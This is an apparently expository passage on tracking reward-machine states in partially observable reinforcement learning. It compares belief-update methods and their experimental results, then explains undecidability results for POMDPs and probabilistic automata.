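The Naive method treats the detector's best guess as the truth. If $\hat\sigma_t$ is the detector's guess for the label at step $t$, the estimated machine state is $\hat u_t=\delta_u(\hat u_{t-1},\hat\sigma_t)$. The method keeps no record of uncertainty, and a single wrong label can leave the estimate wrong for the rest of the run.

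Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps a probability for each machine state. The detector now gives a probability $m_t(\sigma)$ for every possible label $\sigma$, and the update is

$$\tilde u_t(u)=\sum_{(u',\sigma):\;\delta_u(u',\sigma)=u}\tilde u_{t-1}(u')\,m_t(\sigma).$$

Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) uses a detector that maps the whole history directly to a distribution over machine states, without first estimating the labels. The detector can be, for example, a recurrent neural network trained on past histories whose true machine states are known.

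Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, with some ideal detector, it always returns the true probabilities $\Pr(u_t\mid h_t)$. In an MDP all three methods are consistent, because an ideal detector can determine the true label or machine state with certainty. In a POMDP only TDM is consistent, because its ideal detector outputs the right distribution. The Naive method always puts all its weight on one state, so it can't represent a 0.5 probability that pump A has leaked after one run.

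IBU fails for a less obvious reason, which appears when pump A has its alarm and the machine has two states, "no leak yet" and "leaked". If the alarm sounds after the first run and stays silent after the second, the probability of a leak is 0.8 and then falls back to 0.5. Because pump A's condition never changes, the probability that it has ever leaked is also 0.5 after the second run. But IBU can only move probability from "no leak yet" to "leaked", so its probability of "leaked" stays at 0.8 or more whatever the detector reports next. If the detector gives the current probability of a leak in each run, it reports 0.8 and then 0.5, and IBU's probability of "leaked" rises to $1-0.2\times0.5=0.9$.

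In general, the exact calculation needs the joint probability $\Pr(u_{t-1},\sigma_t\mid h_t)$ of the old machine state and the new label. IBU replaces it with the product

$$\Pr(u_{t-1}\mid h_{t-1})\;\Pr(\sigma_t\mid h_t).$$

This ignores anything the latest signal reveals about the past and treats the latest event as independent of earlier ones. The exact update avoids both errors because it stores the hidden state that connects the events.

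The resulting estimate can be too high or too low. Without an alarm, if a detector gives a leak probability of 0.5 for each run, IBU calculates a probability of 0.75 that the pump has leaked at least once in two runs. The correct probability is 0.5 for pump A and 1 for pump B.

### Digging for gold

In Li and colleagues' main example, a robot moves around a grid and has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. It can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite, but it has an estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold.

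Suppose the robot digs $k$ times in a cell that it believes contains gold with probability 0.3. IBU treats the digs as independent, so it calculates the probability that all of them failed as $0.7^k$ and the probability that the robot has gold as $1-0.7^k$.

| Digs in the same cell | IBU's belief | Justified belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
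| 9 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

The cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so if the first dig produced pyrite, the other eight did too. Digging again gives the robot no new information and no new chance of success.

The robot can see its position, so this problem is an MDP, and IBU meets the formal definition of consistency in it. An ideal detector would correctly identify which cells contain gold, and IBU would then make no mistakes. The definition doesn't cover detectors that are only well calibrated, which are the ones that matter in practice. The 0.3 reflects uncertainty about the labelling function itself. If we make the contents of each cell part of the hidden state, the problem becomes a POMDP, and the exact joint belief gives 0.3 after any number of digs.

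In a small grid, the robot can easily correct for this by updating its belief only the first time it digs in each cell. If the contents of different cells are independent, it can still multiply their probabilities of failure. Digging once in a cell with a 0.3 probability of success and once in a cell with a 0.6 probability therefore gives a $1-0.7\times0.4=0.72$ probability of succeeding at least once. Li and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't scale to infinite state spaces, where labels may be linked between similar states. For example, a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, although many of its images show the same object.

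### How the methods behaved in 2024

Li and colleagues tested the methods on the gold-mining task and three harder ones. In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home, and it receives a penalty when it gets home if it ran a red light. In Kitchen, the agent must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car must touch the pillar of a specified colour and then enter a portal.

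For the three harder tasks, they trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour per task, labelled with the true events and machine states. They used equivalent data for every method. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the detectors kept training on data from the policy, so their remaining uncertainty came mostly from what the agent couldn't see. An agent with access to the true labels served as an upper bound. Each result is an average of eight runs.

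On all four tasks, TDM learned about as fast as the agent with true labels and reached about the same final performance. The other methods failed in ways that follow from how they handle uncertainty.

- In the gold-mining task, the Naive agent usually dug in a nearby pyrite cell, which it believed contained gold with probability 0.6, and went straight to the depot. The IBU agent dug repeatedly in the same place. The TDM agent dug in several different cells before delivering.
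- In Traffic Light, the Naive agent often reversed through the intersection. The camera faces forwards, so a reversing agent can't see the light, which is red less than half the time. The Naive agent therefore always concluded that it had broken no rule. IBU and TDM agents waited for green.
- In Kitchen, the IBU agent often never entered the kitchen. Each chore has a one-third chance of being done already, and the agent can't check from outside. IBU counts this as a fresh chance at every step, so after 10 steps it puts the probability that all three chores are done at about 0.95. The correct figure is $1/27$, or about 0.04.

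The Naive agent did well in Kitchen because its best guess was that each chore still needed doing, which gave it a reason to go in and look. All three methods learned Colour Matching. In that task, the detectors are least certain when the car is almost close enough to touch a pillar, and the agent can remove the doubt by driving closer. On a fixed set of random trajectories, where the agent could not do this, only TDM predicted the machine state accurately.

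These agents trained on true rewards, so they received no reward for false beliefs, but using a false belief as an input was enough to mislead them. In the gold-mining task, the agent's value estimate weights each machine state by its reported probability, so raising the reported probability of having gold also raises the estimated value of going to the depot. This probably explains why the agent dug repeatedly.

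Li and colleagues also compared their methods with recurrent PPO, which applies a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to a policy with its own learned memory. Recurrent PPO made little progress on any of the three harder tasks. TDM's detector is also a recurrent network, so this result doesn't show that such networks can't track the machine state. The detector was trained on 2,000 episodes with the correct machine state given at every step, while recurrent PPO had to use occasional rewards to learn what to remember.

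The need for that supervision is also TDM's main drawback. Each new task has a new reward machine, so TDM needs a new detector and new labels, and there may be few examples of rare transitions. Naive and IBU can use any general event detector. In Traffic Light, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images, had no training on the task but detected events for them nearly as well as a network trained on it.

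### Paying the agent for what it believes

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) also learn the reward machine. Their method, Prob-IRM, alternates between training a policy and fitting a machine to noisy records of events. For each record, it samples ten possible versions of what happened. A logic-learning program then finds a simple machine that explains most of these versions, and it may leave rare ones unexplained, treating them as sensor errors. Only the event labels are noisy, since the agent sees the environment state and always knows whether an episode has ended in success or failure.

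Prob-IRM tracks the machine state with IBU. Each event has a sensor, and Bayes' rule turns a reading into a probability. Rare events make this probability lower than one might expect. In a grid of 108 cells with two coffee machines, a detection by a sensor that is right 99 percent of the time gives a probability of

$$\frac{0.99\times2}{0.99\times2+0.01\times106}\approx0.65.$$

The agent's training reward depends on the belief too. It is the expected reward of the machine's next transition, and when success pays 1 and failure pays $-1$, this simplifies to

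$$\big[\tilde u_{t+1}(u_A)-\tilde u_t(u_A)\big]-\big[\tilde u_{t+1}(u_R)-\tilde u_t(u_R)\big],$$

where $u_A$ is the state for success and $u_R$ the state for failure. If the belief starts with no weight on either, the rewards of an episode add up to the final probability of success minus the final probability of failure.

Kaelbling and colleagues defended belief-averaged rewards on the grounds that the agent can't choose what it believes. That defence requires a correct belief update, which IBU is not. An agent that walks into a wall next to a coffee machine stays in the same cell, and its sensor may go off again. Parac and colleagues calculate that three detections in one cell raise the belief that it has coffee from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. The agent can therefore increase its apparent progress by staying where it is.

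They describe this as overestimation, because the repeated readings reflect the same underlying fact. Whether 0.96 is too high depends on the sensor. If it always misreads a cell that it has misread once, the later detections add no information and the justified belief is still 0.65. But if its errors are independent from one reading to the next, three detections are much better evidence than one.

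| Readings in one cell | IBU | Justified, if errors are fresh | Justified, if errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three detections | 0.96 | Above 0.9999 | 0.65 |
| One detection, then two silences | 0.65 | 0.0002 | Cannot happen |

IBU is wrong in every case. It gives too much weight to repeated errors and too little to independent readings, and it can't withdraw a belief after later readings contradict it.

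#### Shaping

Prob-IRM also pays the agent for partial progress. Each machine state $u$ has a potential $\Phi(u)$, equal to the number of machine states minus the length of the shortest path from $u$ to success. The agent averages the potential over its belief and receives an extra reward of

$$\gamma\sum_u\tilde u_{t+1}(u)\,\Phi(u)-\sum_u\tilde u_t(u)\,\Phi(u).$$

When a machine's states are known, this kind of shaping speeds up learning without changing which policies are best. On the coffee task, it made Prob-IRM learn faster and reach slightly higher returns. With IBU, however, some of the shaping reward can be for false progress. If getting coffee moves the machine one transition closer to success and there is no discounting, the three detections above add rewards of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.08.

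#### Results and noise levels

Parac and colleagues tested three levels of sensor confidence, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where 0.8 means that a detection is correct 80 percent of the time. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first events in the task were noisy. They report returns as learning curves:

- On two delivery tasks in a grid-world office, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct, handwritten machine at every noise level, though it took longer to learn. On a task with four locations to visit in order, it succeeded at 1.0 and 0.9 but did worse at 0.8, because of one particularly difficult set of maps.
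- In a continuous world of moving coloured balls, it solved all three tasks at every noise level.
- Recurrent PPO solved none of the office tasks. It did learn two of the three ball tasks, although more slowly, so its failure was less complete than in the 2024 experiments.
- A method that learns machines without allowing for noise usually did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones.

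With confidence at 0.8, performance held up for sequences of up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. A longer task needs more correct detections in a row, so fewer clean examples reach the program that learns the machine.

#### Does the overestimation matter?

Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem with IBU but say it had minimal practical impact in their experiments. The conditions were favourable, though. In the grid with two coffee machines, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensor that is wrong on fewer than 1 in 200 readings. If the simulated sensors draw a new error at every step, as their description suggests, the main experiments include persistent facts but don't test repeated errors.

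In one of two harder additional tests, all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, and the agent with the handwritten machine did worse than the agent that had learned its own. IBU adds a small probability of having finished the task at every step, and an episode ends once the belief in success or failure reaches 0.5, so the handwritten machine can end episodes too early. For example, in the 108-cell grid, when a 99 percent accurate sensor detects no coffee, the probability that the robot is at the coffee is still about 0.0002. Over 500 steps, IBU accumulates this into a 0.09 probability that the robot has coffee, even if it has only paced between two empty cells. With the learned machine, the probability of success built up more slowly.

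In the other test, the sensors were classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. A fixed classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so its errors repeat. Both Prob-IRM and the agent with the handwritten machine settled on policies clearly worse than the best. The classifiers were also less accurate overall, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from repetition.

Prob-IRM has other limitations. If the agent can only reach the office after the coffee, Prob-IRM may learn a machine that leaves out the coffee, because the shorter machine fits every record. It can in theory alternate forever between two machines that each fail to fit some of the evidence, but Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Learning the machine can also be slow. On the four-location task at a confidence of 0.8, learning took 27 percent of the running time on average and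 75 percent in the worst case.

One way to handle persistent facts directly is to learn the labelling function. According to Parac and colleagues, earlier work by Verginis and colleagues does this by updating an estimate for each state as the agent revisits it. On the gold-mining grid, this would mean keeping a belief about the contents of each cell. But the agent must recognise when it has returned to the same state, which is difficult in a continuous world.

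### Labels from a vision-language model

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sensors with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. A language model writes the reward machine from a description of the task, and the vision-language model labels each image with the events that hold in it. In the experiments, Gemma-4-31B did both jobs. The reward machines it wrote matched the reference machines in 114 of 120 attempts. The policy-learning experiments used machines written by experts instead, so those experiments mainly test the labels.

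The belief update in RM-VLM takes the detector's error rates into account. If $\tilde\sigma_t$ is the detected label, then

$$\tilde u_t(u')\;\propto\;\sum_u\tilde u_{t-1}(u)\sum_{\sigma:\;\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u'}P(\sigma\mid u)\,P(\tilde\sigma_t\mid\sigma).$$

$P(\tilde\sigma_t\mid\sigma)$ comes from the model's rates of correct and false detections, which Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate from labelled trajectories. $P(\sigma\mid u)$ is a prior for the true label in each machine state. It can express facts about the world, such as that an object with a shape must also have a colour. The machine can also contain such facts. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it opens, a false detection of an open drawer can't complete the task while the machine is in a state where the drawer is locked.

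Unlike IBU, this update can lower the probability of past progress, because machine states that make the latest label unlikely lose weight. We can test it on pump A, with the alarm as the detector. Let the prior probability of a leak be 0.5 in the state "no leak yet" and 1 in the state "leaked", since a pump that has leaked once is faulty for good. After an alarm, the probability of "leaked" is 0.8. After silence in the second run, it is

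$$\frac{0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.5\times0.2}{0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.5\times0.2+0.2\times0.5\times0.8}\approx0.69.$$

The correct answer is 0.5, and IBU gave 0.9. The remaining error comes from the prior, under which a pump that hasn't leaked yet has a new 0.5 chance of leaking in every run. For the same reason, a prior of 0.3 per dig with no informative signal would still give a probability of $1-0.7^k$ after $k$ digs in the gold-mining task.

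The update also treats the detector's errors in successive images as independent. Suppose that an event has a prior probability of 0.1 at each step in either machine state, and that the detector catches it 90 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. After one detection, the probability that the event has occurred is 0.67. If nothing moves and the detector gives the same result for two more identical images, the probability rises to 0.89 and then 0.96. It should stay at 0.67, because the extra images contain no new evidence.

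#### Reward and results

RM-VLM pays the agent for changes in the total reward it expects to have earned so far. Let $\alpha_t(u)$ be the expected total up to step $t$, given the detected labels and given that the machine is now in state $u$. The reward at step $t$ is

$$\sum_u\tilde u_t(u)\,\alpha_t(u)-\sum_u\tilde u_{t-1}(u)\,\alpha_{t-1}(u).$$

These rewards add up to the expected total given all the labels. If a later label suggests that an earlier event never happened, the agent loses some of the reward it already received. The formula also works for machines with any reward structure, including tasks that repeat, whereas Prob-IRM's simplified formula assumes a single reward at the end.

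Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared this update with Naive and IBU on 12 tasks in three simulated environments. In a simple grid world and a 3D object-collection environment, the labels were so accurate that the choice of method hardly mattered. The methods differed more in a robotic manipulation environment, where the images are harder to interpret. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

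| Task | Naive | IBU | RM-VLM | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

RM-VLM matched the agent with true labels on three of the four tasks. IBU keeps probabilities but combines them badly in its update, and it did no better than Naive on any task. When Parac, Ardon and colleagues flipped 2 percent of the labels in the grid world, RM-VLM still succeeded in 79 percent of episodes on one task and 85 percent on another, while Naive fell to 55 and 70 percent.

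The exception is the task of closing and locking the drawer and window, where RM-VLM succeeded about half as often as the agent with true labels. It is the only task that requires the model to recognise a closed drawer and window, which it labels least reliably. A model that mistakes a nearly closed drawer for a closed one will probably do so in image after image, and the update can't represent errors that repeat like this. The results don't show whether the errors repeated or were just too frequent. Measuring how often one wrong label follows another would help distinguish the two, since average error rates don't include that information.

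## Why no algorithm can decide hidden-state objectives in general

An agent that knows the model can compute its joint belief exactly after any finite history. Planning with that belief is harder, and when the run has no fixed end, no algorithm solves every problem.

Suppose a robot must deliver coffee to an office with probability above 0.9 and has no time limit. If it observes the state and the events, it can plan over pairs of environment state and reward machine state, as in the first section. There are finitely many pairs, and a linear program with one variable per pair gives the highest probability of finishing the task from each. The same approach works for objectives about endless runs, such as returning to a charging station again and again, with a different kind of automaton in place of the reward machine.

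If the state is hidden, the agent plans on distributions over pairs, and there are infinitely many such distributions. Whether the robot can reach its goal with a probability above 0.9 is then undecidable, meaning no program can answer correctly for every POMDP, however much time and memory it has. The same is true of any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

The difficulty is in proving that no plan succeeds with probability above 0.9. A program can compute the best probability of success for one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and these values rise towards the best probability without a time limit. If that probability is above 0.9, the program eventually finds a plan that proves it. Otherwise the search goes on forever, because checking plans up to any given length doesn't rule out a longer one that exceeds 0.9.

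### Planning without signals

The proofs use probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter $a$ has a matrix $M_a$ that contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state. If $\pi$ is the distribution over starting states and $f$ is a vector with 1 for every accepting state and 0 for the rest, the automaton accepts the word $a_1a_2\dots a_m$ with probability

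$$\pi^{T}M_{a_1}M_{a_2}\cdots M_{a_m}f.$$

The emptiness problem asks whether any word has an acceptance probability above a threshold $\lambda$.

*Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) describes these automata as POMDPs in which the agent observes nothing. The letters are the actions, and a policy is a word, because the agent never receives a signal that could affect its next choice. The pumps without their alarms are examples. The product $\pi^{T}M_{a_1}\cdots M_{a_m}$ is the agent's belief after $m$ actions, so the emptiness problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions produces a belief that assigns probability greater than $\lambda$ to the accepting states.

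We turn this into a question about reaching a goal by adding a "stop" action that leads from accepting states to the goal and from all other states to a dead end. The agent then reaches the goal with the acceptance probability of the word it chose before stopping. Choosing randomly between words doesn't help, because their average acceptance probability can't exceed $\lambda$ unless the acceptance probability of at least one word does. An algorithm that decides whether a POMDP agent can reach a goal with probability above $\lambda$ would therefore also solve the emptiness problem.

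Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, credits Nasu and Honda (1969) with the first proof that no algorithm solves the emptiness problem. Most of the literature instead credits a 1971 monograph by Paz, which reproduces their proof. Condon and Lipton sketched an independent proof in 1989, and Madani, Hanks and Condon published it in detail in 2003.

### A proof by matching words

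Nasu and Honda's proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is a puzzle about pairs of words. Here is a small case:

| Pair | Top word | Bottom word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

The aim is to choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the top words joined together spell the same string as the bottom words. The sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 works here, because both rows spell 101110011. No algorithm can decide for every list of pairs whether a solution exists, because we can encode any computer program as a list that has a solution exactly when the program halts.

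In the reduction, the agent has one action per pair, and a plan spells out a top word and a bottom word. A finite automaton can't store words of unlimited length, but it can convert each word into a probability. Before reading each digit, it tosses a hidden fair coin. At the first heads, it commits to accepting if the digit is 1 and to rejecting if the digit is 0. If heads never comes up, it rejects. The $k$-th digit decides the outcome with probability $2^{-k}$, so the acceptance probability is the word's value as a binary fraction. For example, 101 gives $1/2+1/8=0.625$.

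Two different words can have the same fraction if they differ only in zeros at the end. This happens with the sequence 1, 3, 2, which spells 101110 on top and 1011100 below. Rote prevents it by inserting a 1 after every digit of every word.

Let $\phi$ be the fraction for the top word and $\psi$ the fraction for the bottom word. The automaton now has to test whether they are equal, and it can do this by choosing one of three procedures at random:

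- With probability 1/2, it reads both words and accepts if both readings accept.
- With probability 1/4, it reads the top word twice with separate coins and accepts unless both readings accept.
- With probability 1/4, it does the same with the bottom word.

The total acceptance probability is

$$\tfrac12\phi\psi+\tfrac14(1-\phi^2)+\tfrac14(1-\psi^2)=\tfrac12-\tfrac14(\phi-\psi)^2.$$

The score is 1/2 if the words match and less if they don't. The sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 scores exactly 1/2. The sequence 1, 3 spells 1011 and 10111, which become $223/256$ and $895/1024$ after the extra 1s are added, and its score is about 0.000002 below 1/2. An algorithm that could decide whether any nonempty plan scores at least 1/2 would solve Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

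The emptiness problem requires a score strictly above a threshold, so the proof needs one more step. Rote halves the score and adds a small bonus that shrinks with every action. For plans of a given length, every halved score is a multiple of a known unit, and the bonus is exactly one unit. A plan that doesn't match falls at least one unit short of 1/4, so the bonus can't lift it above 1/4, but a matching plan ends up just above 1/4. Fijalkow skips this step and infers the strict version directly from the other one, an inference that Rote calls invalid.

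The resulting automaton needs only 15 states and 5 letters. A later paper, Rote's *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024), proves undecidability for a single automaton with 7 states and 5 letters, where only the starting distribution varies. In POMDP terms, the world, the actions and the goal are fixed, but no algorithm gives the right answer for every prior belief. With two states, the emptiness problem is decidable.

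### Why approximation doesn't help

Condon and Lipton's proof rules out even an algorithm that is right to within a small error. Such an algorithm would be useful, since few people would care whether a robot succeeds with probability 0.5 or 0.499998.

The proof starts from a two-counter machine, a program with finitely many internal states and two counters that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. The agent's actions write out a transcript of the machine's run, with each counter value written as a row of identical symbols. The automaton can check that the transcript begins and ends correctly and follows the machine's rules, but it can't check directly that a counter went from 5,000 to 5,001, because it can't store arbitrarily large numbers.

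It uses coins for this too. In Rote's version, the automaton compares a row of $i$ symbols with a row of $j$ symbols by tossing four coins:

| Coin | Tosses | Probability that every toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Two per symbol in the first row | $4^{-i}$ |
| Orange | Two per symbol in the second row | $4^{-j}$ |
| Blue | One per symbol in either row | $2^{-(i+j)}$ |
| Green | One per symbol in either row | $2^{-(i+j)}$ |

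If red or orange always comes up heads and neither blue nor green does, the result is "different". In the reverse case the result is "same", and otherwise there is no result. When $i=j$, all four coins have the same chance of always coming up heads, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. When the rows differ in length, the coin for the shorter row has the best chance of always coming up heads. The automaton also keeps track of $i-j$ modulo 12, so it always detects a difference that isn't a multiple of 12. Any other difference is at least 12, which makes "different" at least $2^{11}=2048$ times as likely as "same".

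A transcript counts as correct if every comparison in it gives "same" and as incorrect if every comparison gives "different". Almost always, neither happens, so the agent has to keep submitting the transcript. The automaton accepts as soon as one transcript counts as correct and rejects once ten have counted as incorrect.

If the machine halts, the agent can submit a true transcript. Each such submission is equally likely to count as correct or incorrect, so the probability of ten incorrect results before the first correct one is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. With enough repetitions, the automaton accepts with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every transcript contains an error, and the automaton rejects with probability at least 0.99 whatever the agent does.

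We can bring these two numbers as close to 1 as we like by adjusting the construction. Therefore, no algorithm can compute the best probability for every POMDP to within a fixed error below 0.5, because such an algorithm could distinguish POMDPs with a best probability near 1 from those with one near 0. A program can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by always answering 0.5.

The plans in this proof are very long. Rote roughly estimates that a computation of $m$ steps needs about $5\cdot4^{m^2}$ repetitions of the transcript, which is 1.3 million for 3 steps and more than 5 quadrillion for 5.

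### Which objectives are decidable

Whether a problem is decidable depends on the objective, on how certain the agent has to be and on how much memory it may use. The standard objectives for runs without a fixed end are as follows:

- Reachability: the agent visits a goal state at least once, as when a robot delivers a package.
- Büchi: the agent visits goal states infinitely often, as when a robot keeps returning to its charging station.
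- coBüchi: the agent visits bad states only finitely often, as when a pump eventually stops leaking for good.
- Parity: every state has a whole number called its priority, and the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often has to be even.

Parity objectives can express the other three. For a Büchi objective, goal states have priority 0 and all others have priority 1. For a coBüchi objective, bad states have priority 1 and all others have priority 2. Every formula of linear temporal logic (a standard language for stating what should happen over time) also translates into a parity objective.

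An agent can achieve an objective almost surely if some policy succeeds with probability exactly 1. It can achieve the objective limit-surely if some policies succeed with probability as close to 1 as desired, even if none reaches 1. The table combines results from *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) and *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025). "Exponential" means that an algorithm exists and its running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

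| Objective | Almost-sure, unlimited memory | Almost-sure, finite memory | Limit-sure, either memory | Above a threshold, either memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Exponential | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Büchi | Exponential | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| coBüchi | Undecidable | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Parity | Undecidable | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable |

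The last two columns are the same for every objective because reachability is a special case of the others. If the agent can't leave the goal after reaching it, visiting it once, visiting it infinitely often and eventually staying there are equivalent. Restricting the agent to finite memory doesn't help in these columns because the plans in the proofs are finite words, which such an agent can store.

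Almost-sure reachability is easier because the agent doesn't need exact probabilities. It only has to track the belief support, the set of states that are still possible, and a POMDP with $n$ states has at most $2^n-1$ such sets. An algorithm can therefore plan in a finite MDP whose states are these sets. The same is true of almost-sure Büchi objectives.

For coBüchi objectives, the belief support can be misleading. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states, $q_0$ and $q_1$, and no informative signals. The objective is to stop visiting $q_1$ eventually, which the agent can't ensure. A pump that might break permanently on any run behaves similarly. After every run, "working" and "broken" are both possible, but the probability that the pump still works falls towards 0. An agent that tracks only the support can't distinguish the second run from the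 thousandth. Belly and colleagues show that whether we label the set {working, broken} as good or as bad, we get wrong answers on some problems.

If the agent has unlimited memory and only needs a positive probability of success, the results are reversed, and Chatterjee and colleagues list coBüchi as decidable and Büchi as undecidable.

### When one probability decides the answer

Condon and Lipton's gap doesn't settle the limit-sure column, since a best probability of 0.99 isn't 1. The value 1 problem is to decide whether a probabilistic automaton has words with acceptance probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. Bertoni conjectured in the 1970s that it was decidable, but Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in *Probabilistic Automata on Finite Words* (2010) that it isn't. Their proof uses a small gadget that also shows how sensitive the answer can be to a single transition probability.

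We can describe the gadget with a pump whose condition is drawn afresh for each run. The pump is sound with probability $x$ and faulty otherwise, and it has no alarm. The agent runs the pump in batches and decides when each batch ends. A hidden coin toss at the start determines which rule applies:

- Heads: the agent wins if the pump was sound throughout at least one batch.
- Tails: the agent loses if the pump was faulty throughout at least one batch, and otherwise wins.

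If the agent never completes a batch, it loses on heads and wins on tails, so it can always win with probability 1/2. More batches improve its chances on heads but reduce them on tails. If batch $i$ consists of $n_i$ runs, the agent wins with probability

$$\frac12\Big[1-\prod_i\big(1-x^{n_i}\big)\Big]+\frac12\prod_i\big(1-(1-x)^{n_i}\big).$$

If $x\le1/2$, then $x^{n_i}\le(1-x)^{n_i}$ for every batch, so the first product is at least as large as the second, and the total can't exceed 1/2.

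To win with a probability near 1, the agent needs the first product to be close to 0 and the second close to 1. The first product tends to 0 if the sum of $x^{n_i}$ diverges. The second is at least 1 minus the sum of $(1-x)^{n_i}$, so that sum has to be small. We can try to meet both conditions by choosing $n_i$ such that $x^{n_i}=1/i$, since the sum of $1/i$ diverges. This means $n_i=\log i/\log(1/x)$, and therefore

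$$(1-x)^{n_i}=i^{-p},\qquad p=\frac{\log(1-x)}{\log x}.$$

The sum of $i^{-p}$ is finite exactly when $p>1$, or equivalently when $x>1/2$. The agent can then make the sum as small as it likes by starting at a large $i$. Rounding each $n_i$ up to a whole number doesn't affect this, because $x^{n_i}$ is still at least $x/i$.

| $x$ | Exponent $p$ | Best probability of winning | Batches needed to win with probability 0.99 |
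|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.5 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Impossible |
| 0.51 | 1.06 | Arbitrarily close to 1 | About $10^{56}$ |
| 0.6 | 1.79 | Arbitrarily close to 1 | About 44,000 |

(The last column is for this schedule and ignores the rounding.) The best probability therefore jumps from 0.5 to 1 as $x$ passes 1/2. If the true value of $x$ is exactly 1/2, an agent that has estimated $x$ from data can never be sure which side of 1/2 $x$ is on.

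If the agent could see the state, it would win with probability 1 for every $x$ above 0. It would end every batch after one run on heads, eventually getting a sound one, and would never complete a batch on tails. In general, whether an agent in a fully observed MDP can reach a goal with probability 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, depends only on which transitions are possible.

To prove that the value 1 problem is undecidable, we replace each pump run with a complete reading of a word by another automaton. The agent chooses the word, and $x$ becomes its acceptance probability. If some word has an acceptance probability above 1/2, the agent can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Otherwise it can't do better than 1/2. An algorithm for the value 1 problem would therefore also solve the emptiness problem. Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj show in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic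 Leaktight Automata* that the value 1 problem remains undecidable even for automata with a single probabilistic transition.

#### Counting without limit

A variation on the gadget shows why unlimited memory makes almost-sure parity objectives harder. In this version there is no coin toss, and the batches go on forever. The agent wants infinitely many batches in which the pump was sound throughout and only finitely many in which it was faulty throughout. This is a parity objective, with priority 1 for an all-faulty batch, 2 for an all-sound batch and 3 for any other batch.

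Because the batches are independent, the Borel–Cantelli lemmas imply that, with probability 1, infinitely many batches are entirely sound if the sum of $x^{n_i}$ diverges, and only finitely many are entirely faulty if the sum of $(1-x)^{n_i}$ is finite. For $x>1/2$, the schedule above satisfies both conditions, so the agent succeeds with probability 1. For $x\le1/2$, no schedule satisfies both, and the probability of success is 0.

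The schedule requires the agent to count to ever larger numbers. An agent with finite memory can't keep making its batches longer, so for every $x<1$, all-faulty batches keep occurring as long as it keeps completing batches, and its probability of success is 0.

Chatterjee and colleagues recommend asking whether an agent can succeed with probability 1, partly because they consider the answer robust to errors in the transition probabilities. This is true for policies with finite memory, the kind their algorithm looks for. With unlimited memory, the answer can depend on whether $x$ is 0.5 or 0.500001.

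#### Is the sensitivity to blame?

*Deciding the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (2015), a longer version of the paper by Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, gives an explanation for the undecidability that is related to borderline cases such as $x=1/2$. In a version of the gadget with batches of equal length $n$, the number of batches must grow exponentially with $n$, so the outcome depends on how quickly different probabilities shrink. Comparing two such rates can require arbitrarily many decimal places, and those decimals can encode Post's problem.

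But borderline cases can't be the whole explanation. Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues (2017) studied automata whose possible transitions are known but whose transition probabilities are not. Some of these automata have value 1 for every choice of the missing probabilities, and others have value 1 for none. No algorithm can tell these two groups apart, even though the exact probabilities don't affect the answer in either group.

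### What undecidability leaves open

These results apply to methods that have to work for every POMDP over an unlimited horizon. They don't show that any particular POMDP is unsolvable. We solved the pump gadget by hand for every value of $x$, and many practical problems have structure that makes them even easier.

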